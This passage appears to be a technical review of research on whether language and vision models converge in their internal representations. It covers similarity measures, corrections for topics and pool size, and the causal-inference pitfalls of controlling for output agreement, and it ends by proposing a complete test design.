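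They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pictures and captions. For each measure, they then correlated similarity with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
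| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than shuffled pairs by either kind of measure, but only the neighbour score kept its trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The correction is a much harder test for CKA than for the neighbour score. Unrelated models have an expected neighbour score of about 0.01 on 1,024 inputs, however wide they are, so the correction subtracts a similar small amount from every pair. The trend was therefore almost certain to remain after the correction, though the result still shows that width and depth didn't cause it.

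Shuffling the captions doesn't control for topics, because it also removes the match in topic between captions and pictures. After a shuffle, the caption of a castle may be paired with a picture of a beetle. In the example with sixteen topics, the strong language model scores 0.14 with the correct captions and about 0.01 with shuffled ones. The corrected score is still about 0.13, although the models share only topics.

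A researcher could shuffle captions only within each topic. The strong model would then score 0.14 before and after the shuffle, so the corrected score would be about 0. In their appendix, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting shuffles this way when inputs come in groups, because the significance test is otherwise invalid. They use unrestricted shuffles in their tests on pictures and captions.

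### What happens in a larger pool

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a red sports car may have a lorry and a motorcycle among its neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. Two models can agree on such a list if they both recognise vehicles. With a million pictures, the neighbours are other sports cars, and the models have to agree on finer distinctions to produce similar lists.

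Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept Huh and colleagues' 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in pools of up to a million Wikipedia pictures or 15 million pictures from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2 with OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table sets their scores beside those expected from two models that share only sixteen equal topics, if the language model draws 85% of its neighbours from the right one:

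| Pool | Neighbours per picture | Expected from sixteen topics | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| 15 million | 150,000 (1% of the pool) | 0.136 | About the same as with 10 neighbours among 1,024 |

Shared topics explain why the score falls sharply as the pool grows if the number of neighbours is fixed, but stays level if that number grows with the pool. They also fit the finding that better language models no longer scored higher with ten neighbours among a million pictures, but did again with 10,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original capability trend reflected coarse categories.

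However, the observed scores for a single neighbour are higher than expected from sixteen topics alone, even in the small pool. The models may agree on finer distinctions, or some topics may be very small, such as two pictures of the same bridge.

Few matches remain in the large pool. A score of 0.001 on 1,024 queries is one matched picture, and a score of 0.008 with ten neighbours is about 80 matches out of 10,240. Koepke and colleagues looked at examples from the large pools and found that most of the matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed.

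The score doesn't always fall as the pool grows. Two sizes of OpenLlama agreed on the single nearest neighbour for about 60% of queries at every pool size tested, up to a million. The score for two vision models with different training also fell much less than it did for pairs of a vision model and a language model. But two models of the same kind receive exactly the same words or pixels, while the language model in a mixed pair receives a short caption that leaves out most of what is in the picture. To test whether this missing detail caused the fall, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, write descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. Scores were higher with these descriptions but still fell as the pool grew.

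The trend's disappearance is weaker evidence than the fall in the scores. If every score shrinks to a tenth of its former value, so does the difference between a strong and a weak language model, even if the strong one still finds 50% more matches. A fairer comparison would use the ratio between the models' scores, with many more than 1,024 queries to count the few remaining matches accurately.

### Newer models and better captions

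Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models. They fitted a line relating performance on a benchmark to similarity with DINOv2 in 19 models from Huh and colleagues' study, then used it to predict the similarity of 36 newer models. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than predicting the newer models' average similarity every time, and negative if they are worse than that.

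| Benchmark | $R^2$ for the 19 older models | $R^2$ for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend line therefore doesn't fit the newer models on four of the six benchmarks, and in Koepke and colleagues' plots the newer models' similarity levels off. A negative $R^2$ alone wouldn't show that leveling off, because a trend that continued with a gentler slope could also produce one. The vision models may also limit the similarity. All four were versions of DINOv2, and Koepke and colleagues didn't test what happens when vision and language models improve together.

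Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected the captions instead. Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about what the picture shows. Koepke and colleagues' Wikipedia collection contains the caption "coat of arms" 2,716 times and "Town hall" 2,361 times. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, on several collections of captions, using 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours:

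| Captions | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and neighbour score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| CC3M: short, written by a model | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |

They conclude that the trend persists in newer models if captions are clean and informative. The intervals for the Wikipedia and DOCCI trends overlap so much that the two trends could be equally strong. These intervals come from a standard formula that treats the 21 models as independent. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is greater.

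This result is consistent with the levelling-off. Herbst and colleagues' 21 models include older ones, such as BLOOMZ, and a relation that rises and then flattens still gives a positive correlation over its whole range. The correlation among the newer models alone would show whether they continue to converge.

Sorting pictures by main subject might be enough to produce the trend, which persisted with shortened captions. Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut each description to a tenth of its length while keeping the main subject. One description of a teddy bear lost the brown nose, tan paws and black eyes, but kept the bear, its hat and the dresser behind it. If the trend depended on fine detail, the correlation should have fallen considerably, but it fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. The comparison also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, the setting that Koepke and colleagues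 found to be coarse.

Both studies suggest that something other than general performance makes language models resemble vision models. Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 with ARC-Challenge on the DOCCI captions, but no significant correlation with GSM8K, and the old trend also failed worst on GSM8K. As Herbst and colleagues point out, science and general-knowledge questions require knowledge of the world, while arithmetic mostly doesn't. That knowledge would help a model group captions by topic and make finer distinctions between them.

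Evidence from sound and video is limited. Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour agreement between language and video models rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger sizes of video model. Koepke and colleagues found a slight rise for video and none for sound.

### Neighbours, distances and rankings

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes Gröger and colleagues' distinction between local and global structure. It argues that the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA depends on how close they are, so the two measures differ in more than scale.

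To separate the two differences, You and colleagues used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The tree has $n-1$ links for $n$ inputs, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After they corrected it with shuffled pairings, this score also rose with capability. When they gave less credit for shared neighbours or links whose lengths differed, the trend weakened at both scales.

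The tree is partly local, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. One link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the tree consists of such links. Shared topics would also raise the tree score. If two models share only tight topics of 64 pictures, about 2/64 of their links match, or 3%, compared with 0.2% for unrelated models. The unrestricted shuffles don't remove this difference.

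The requirement on distances can also be extremely strict. At the middle setting, a shared link keeps 37% of its credit if its lengths in the two models differ by 1%, and less than 1% if they differ by 5%. Two models with nearly the same geometry could fail this test, so a flat trend at the stricter settings is weak evidence against convergence.

A result from Koepke and colleagues supports You and colleagues' main point. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare the full ranking of distances between inputs, which makes it a global measure that ignores exact lengths. Among the 19 older models, corrected RSA still had correlations of roughly 0.8 with performance on HellaSwag and Wikitext. So at least one global measure keeps its trend after correction, although the trend didn't continue in the newer models.

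To find where the agreement in these rankings comes from, Koepke and colleagues reduced DINOv2's representations of ImageNet pictures and OpenLlama's representations of their descriptions to the few directions with the most variance. Agreement was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Adding the other directions brought each model's ranking closer to its own full ranking, so they weren't noise. CKA hardly changed as directions were added, because the top three carried 80% of its weight. The same weakness makes CKA so sensitive to a few class labels.

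Neighbour agreement depends on more than three directions. Herbst and colleagues could reduce the language models' representations to about 100 dimensions before agreement fell much. Broad topics could still account for this, since a hundred evenly spaced topics would fill 99 dimensions.

### Agreement within a topic

Testing whether models converge on more than topics requires comparing them within a topic. Koepke and colleagues did part of this with ImageNet, whose classes can serve as narrow topics. They had Gemini describe each picture, then used RSA to compare DINOv2 with 12 language models within each of the 1,000 classes.

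Within classes, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. Their agreement about how whole classes relate to one another was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to agreement among vision models, then, vision and language models agreed about as well within classes as between classes. This is hard to reconcile with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure.

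However, a class can contain smaller topics. Pictures of beagles may show them on grass, on a sofa or in snow, and Gemini's descriptions would mention the setting. Two models could therefore agree within the class by sorting the pictures by setting. Koepke and colleagues also don't relate the within-class scores to the language models' capability, so the scores don't show whether better models agree more.

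A direct test of the capability trend would have these steps:

1. Choose pictures with known topics and many pictures per topic. People or separate models should define the topics, so that the compared models don't influence them.
2. Compute neighbour scores only within each topic, as described earlier for image classes.
3. Shuffle the captions within each topic and repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of layers, to find the score expected by chance.
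4. Plot the corrected scores against capability for weak and strong language models, and repeat this with weak and strong vision models.
5. Divide the topics into smaller ones, such as beagles on grass, and run the test again.

If better language models differ from weaker ones only in sorting captions into topics more reliably, their within-topic scores should stay near chance at every level of capability. A rise in those scores with capability would be evidence of convergence on distinctions finer than topic. If the scores rose within broad topics but not within narrow ones, that would also show how fine the shared distinctions are.

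The captions have to distinguish pictures within a topic. If the captions for three town halls all read "Town hall", a language model can't determine which of the first two looks more like the third. A flat result with such captions would be due to missing information, not a lack of convergence. Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet descriptions are detailed enough, and their 12 language models and 1,000 classes would suffice for a first attempt.

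## When does controlling for performance remove the effect being tested?

Controlling for performance removes the effect being tested if models become alike by becoming good at the same tasks. Shared answers would then be part of how models converge, and a comparison that holds them fixed would test only whether capable models are more alike than their shared answers would explain. Researchers therefore have to decide what causes what before they choose a control.

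### Why hard tasks might make models alike

Cao and Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They called this the *contravariance principle*. Almost any network can learn to tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Part of the principle is true by definition. If everything that solves the harder task also solves the easier one, the harder task can't have more solutions.

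Huh and colleagues apply the principle to models that learn many tasks at once. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as the number of tasks grows. They call this the *multitask scaling hypothesis*.

Networks A and B from the cat and truck example share only the object and have a CKA of 0.5. If both are instead trained to name the object, the light and the direction, and each records the three features equally strongly, their similarity matrices are identical and CKA is 1. The tasks have made the networks alike, but a researcher who subtracts the label matrices for all three tasks has nothing left to compare and could mistake complete convergence for no convergence.

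Landau and Keren think that what a representation is about depends on its function, and that it may therefore not make sense to assess its content apart from any task.

Huh and colleagues also propose two routes to convergence that don't depend on the number of tasks. Larger models may come closer to the best possible representation, and they may have a stronger preference for simple solutions. Huh and colleagues include simplicity because two models can give the same answers on the training data with different internal representations. Either route could make capable models more alike even at a fixed level of output agreement, so a controlled test could still detect this convergence.

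### A proof for networks without spare neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They mainly consider networks whose neurons apply a simple nonlinear step, such as the *ReLU*, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of neurons in a layer whose nonlinear step the network needs to reach a given loss.

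Suppose two networks reach that loss, and linear maps exactly relate their representations in both this layer and the next. If the layer has $d$ neurons, at least a fraction $m/d$ of them must match neurons in the other network one to one, apart from scaling. With 1,000 neurons and a task that needs 800, at least 80% match. They must match because the ReLU has a kink at zero. A linear map can rotate or stretch a representation but can't remove a kink, so if the two networks had kinks in different places, no linear map could relate their next layers.

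Another theorem is about *minimal* networks, in which no neuron duplicates the work of others in its layer. If the last layers of two such networks are linearly related, the layers before them almost always match too, and so on back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*.

This would mean that shared outputs determine most of what minimal networks do internally, given Roeder and colleagues' result that networks with identical probabilities have linearly related last layers. Finding no excess similarity would then not be evidence for or against the networks having converged.

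These conditions are hard to meet, though. If the last layers match only approximately, the mismatch can grow with each earlier layer. If it can double at each layer, its square, which the guarantee depends on, can grow about a thousandfold over five layers. Braun and colleagues' digit network evidently wasn't minimal, since its 1,024 hidden neurons had room to encode a picture of two elephants. Yamins and Nayebi leave open how close trained networks come to being minimal, but suspect that large models use much of their width, because adding capacity keeps lowering their loss.

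CKA can be low even where the theorems apply, because copying a neuron changes the similarity matrix without adding information. The theorems are also about two solutions to the same task, so they don't explain similarity between language and vision models.

Having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them more similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, makes this objection, noting that a few very different solutions are more varied than many nearly identical ones.

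Evidence from recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, although their weights became less similar. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that normally settle on one solution but reach a different one when training penalises similarity to it. The task in that study allowed several solutions, and a bias toward simple ones made the networks alike.

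### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The objection is a claim about causes, which we can draw as two paths:

- capability → output agreement → similarity
- capability → similarity

The lower path covers every way in which capability could make models alike other than through shared answers.

In this picture, output agreement is a *mediator*, a step on the way from a cause to its effect. A *confounder* is a common cause of both the cause and the effect. Release date could be one, if newer models are more capable and also have more similar training data. A *collider* is a common effect of two things. For example, two unrelated diseases may each put people in hospital, so hospital patients without one disease are more likely to have the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to control for a confounder can bias an estimate, as can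 controlling for a collider.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that researchers can't identify a good control from correlations alone. For instance, controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect they want to measure.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose that raising capability by one standard deviation raises output agreement by 0.8 standard deviations, and that raising agreement by one raises similarity by 0.5. Capability also raises similarity directly by 0.2. The *total effect* of capability on similarity is

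$$0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6.$$

With agreement held fixed, only the *direct effect* of 0.2 remains.

The total effect supports the multitask argument's prediction that models become more alike as they become more capable. The direct effect supports the stronger claim that excess similarity rises with capability. If the direct effect were zero, the total effect would still be 0.4, which would support only the weaker claim.

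The two effects can have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. Similarly, if capability had a direct effect of −0.1 on similarity, the total effect would still be 0.3, so better models would be more alike overall. But among pairs with the same output agreement, the better models would be less alike.

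These sums work only if the effects are linear. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, so the drug has an effect if we hold aspirin at a normal dose but none if we hold it at zero. Capability might likewise raise similarity only in pairs that already agree on most answers. A researcher should therefore estimate the direct effect at several levels of agreement.

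To combine these estimates, Pearl weights them by how common each level is under the starting condition. For strong pairs ($c_1$) and weak pairs ($c_0$), with similarity $S$ and agreement $a$, this gives

$$\sum_a\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid c_1,a]-\mathbb{E}[S\mid c_0,a]\big)\,P(a\mid c_0).$$

The formula assumes that nothing else distorts the comparison. It also requires strong pairs at every level of agreement found among the weak ones.

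### When weak and strong pairs don't overlap

Often there are no such pairs. Two models with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of the items, whereas two models with 50% accuracy on a ten-class task agree on only about 28% if their errors are independent and random.

A regression will still produce an estimate, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose similarity depends only on agreement, staying near 0.1 at low agreement, rising steeply around 60%, and levelling off at 0.9. If all the weak pairs agree on 20% to 40% of the items and all the strong pairs on 80% to 100%, similarity hardly changes with agreement within either group. A linear regression would estimate almost no effect of agreement and attribute nearly the whole difference of 0.8 to capability.

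Researchers can check for this before computing similarity scores by plotting output agreement against capability. If weak and strong pairs don't overlap in output agreement, researchers can't estimate the direct effect of capability without assuming how similarity varies with agreement.

A few weak pairs that agree unusually often don't solve the problem, because those models probably share ancestry. Suppose common ancestry is unrelated to capability and raises both agreement and similarity by 0.4, in the same units as before. A researcher who doesn't know about the ancestry still estimates the total effect correctly, at 0.6. But after controlling for agreement, the estimated direct effect is −0.16 instead of 0.2. At any given level of agreement, the weaker pairs are more closely related, which raises their similarity and biases the estimate downward.

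*An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* describes the same dilemma in research on age and mortality. If a mediator and the outcome have an unmeasured common cause, leaving the mediator out removes a path from the analysis, but including it introduces bias. In the paper's simulations, including the mediator did more harm, though this depends on how strong each effect is.

### Similar representations may cause shared answers

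Similarity between two networks' representations could also be a cause of their agreement rather than an effect. Pressure to give the right answers shapes a network's representations during training, but the trained network computes its answers from those representations.

We can't determine from correlations alone whether agreement affects similarity or similarity affects agreement. In the example with a total effect of 0.6, capability has a correlation of 0.8 with agreement and 0.6 with similarity, and agreement and similarity have a correlation of 0.66. The same three correlations would arise if capability raised similarity directly by 0.6, while agreement rose by 0.63 with capability and by 0.28 with similarity. Controlling for agreement would again leave 0.2, although the true direct effect would be 0.6.

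In this second version, agreement is a collider, and controlling for it can create an association where none exists. Suppose capability has no effect on similarity but raises agreement by 0.6, and similarity raises agreement by 0.3. The estimated effect of capability on similarity, controlling for agreement, is then −0.28, so better models appear to diverge. This happens because a weak pair needs more internal similarity than a strong pair to reach the same agreement.

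Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for a consequence of the outcome can still give a valid test of whether an effect is zero. That exception doesn't help here, because capability by itself also raises agreement, since more capable models share more correct answers.

An experiment could settle the direction of causation by changing agreement and measuring whether similarity changes too. Nielsen and colleagues came close when they trained students to copy a teacher's probabilities and found that this didn't make the last layers match closely. To measure how much the copying contributed, the experiment would also need equally accurate students trained without the teacher.

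### What happens when researchers select only errors

Comparing networks only on items they get wrong can make unrelated networks look similar. Suppose 20% of images are blurred, 20% have an unusual background, and the two problems occur independently. One network's chosen layer records only blur, and the other's records only the background. Both networks fail on any image with either problem.

Across all the images, the two layers are unrelated and have a CKA of 0. The errors make up 36% of the images, and every sharp image among them must have an unusual background, because otherwise the networks would have got it right. As a result, blur and background have a correlation of −0.8 among the errors. CKA is the square of the correlation when each layer records one feature, so it rises to 0.64.

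Selection can also hide similarity. If both networks record blur and fail only on blurred images, blur doesn't vary among their errors, so no similarity score computed on those errors can detect the shared feature. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* describes the general rule that restricting an analysis to one value of a collider can create an association or change the strength of an existing one.

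Using other models' errors to select the hard images avoids the bias from dropping unanimous items, but it doesn't prevent this distortion, because those models may also fail on blurred images and unusual backgrounds. It does let researchers use the same images for every pair. If they instead score each pair on its own errors, weak and strong pairs are compared on different mixtures of blur and unusual backgrounds, and that difference could look like a capability trend.

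### Why pairs aren't independent observations

Forty models form 780 pairs, but each model appears in 39 of them. If one model has an unusual representation, all 39 of its scores will be low. Suppose half of the variation in pair scores comes from differences between models. The average score is then only as precise as an average of about 39 independent pairs, and its standard error is 4.5 times what the usual formula gives, because that formula treats all 780 pairs as independent.

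Pairs without a common model may depend on each other too. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026), which covers pairwise data in general, treats such pairs as independent only if their individual members are independent. Two versions of Llama and two of Qwen violate this condition, so the score for one Llama-Qwen pair provides a lot of information about the score for the pair made from the other two versions.

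Researchers can test for a trend by shuffling whole models. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes a standard method, the *quadratic assignment procedure*:

1. Put the similarity scores in a table with one row and one column per model, and fit the regression.
2. Shuffle the order of the models, moving each model's row and column together, and fit the regression again.
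3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled data give an effect as large as the real one.

Shuffling rows and columns together preserves the dependence between pairs that share a model. But simple shuffling also breaks the link between similarity and output agreement, so it isn't suitable for testing the direct effect. A variant called *double semi-partialling* first removes the part of capability that agreement predicts, then shuffles only the remainder.

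Shuffling assumes that models are interchangeable apart from what the test examines. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) states this assumption for the errors of such a regression. Models from the same family aren't interchangeable with models from other families, so a researcher should keep one model per family or shuffle in a way that preserves the families.

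To get a confidence interval, the researcher can draw models at random, with replacement, and recompute the effect from the pairs they form. A model drawn twice forms a pair with itself, and the researcher has to leave out that pair's perfect score. If the models belong to families, the researcher should draw families instead.

### A complete test

A test that deals with these problems would need a dozen lineages of models that share no base model, teacher or developer, and whose training data are as different as possible. Each lineage would include models at four levels of capability. Training data will be the hardest to keep separate, because most developers use text and images from the web. Researchers could train smaller models themselves on data that don't overlap.

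The test would proceed as follows:

1. Measure capability on tasks that play no part in the similarity comparison.
2. Choose test items with verified answers and many items per class. Have models from other lineages sort them by difficulty, and use the same items for every pair.
3. Record the output agreement of every pair from different lineages. Twelve lineages with four models each give 1,056 such pairs. Also record how similar the models' logits are, since agreement alone misses shared confidence. Check that weak and strong pairs overlap on both.
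4. Compute nearest-neighbour scores within each class. As a second measure, compute CKA after removing the label similarity matrix.
5. Do this at several fixed depths, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and at the last hidden layer. Report every depth instead of keeping the best match.
6. Repeat the measurements on untrained networks of the same designs and sizes, because Usama and Chang found that untrained language models can be more alike than trained ones.
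7. Estimate the total effect of capability, then the direct effect at several levels of agreement. Test the total effect by shuffling capability levels within each lineage, use double semi-partialling with the same restriction for the direct effect, and resample whole lineages for the confidence intervals.

The researchers should choose the measures and depths in advance, and also state what each result would mean:

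| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Similarity doesn't rise with capability | These models show no capability trend. |
| Similarity rises equally in untrained networks of the same designs and sizes | Size or architecture can explain the trend. |
| Similarity rises overall, but not within classes or at equal agreement | Shared answers can explain the trend. Learning the same tasks may have made the models alike, but there is no sign of anything further. |
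| Similarity rises overall and within classes, but not at equal agreement | Better models share distinctions finer than the labels. These may be a product of the tasks, and the test can't separate them from shared answers. |
| Similarity rises at equal agreement, but only in the last layer | The control probably missed something about the outputs, such as confidence. |
| Similarity rises at equal agreement, within classes and at several depths, but not in untrained networks | Excess similarity rises with capability, so the models converge beyond their shared answers. |
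| Similarity falls at equal agreement | Better models may differ more in what the answers leave open, or agreement may be a collider. Only a training experiment could decide. |
| Weak and strong pairs don't overlap in agreement | The test can measure the total effect but not the direct one. |

A flat result is evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval is narrow. With only twelve lineages, the interval could easily be wide, so the researchers should decide beforehand how small an effect must be to treat it as zero, such as a tenth of the total effect.
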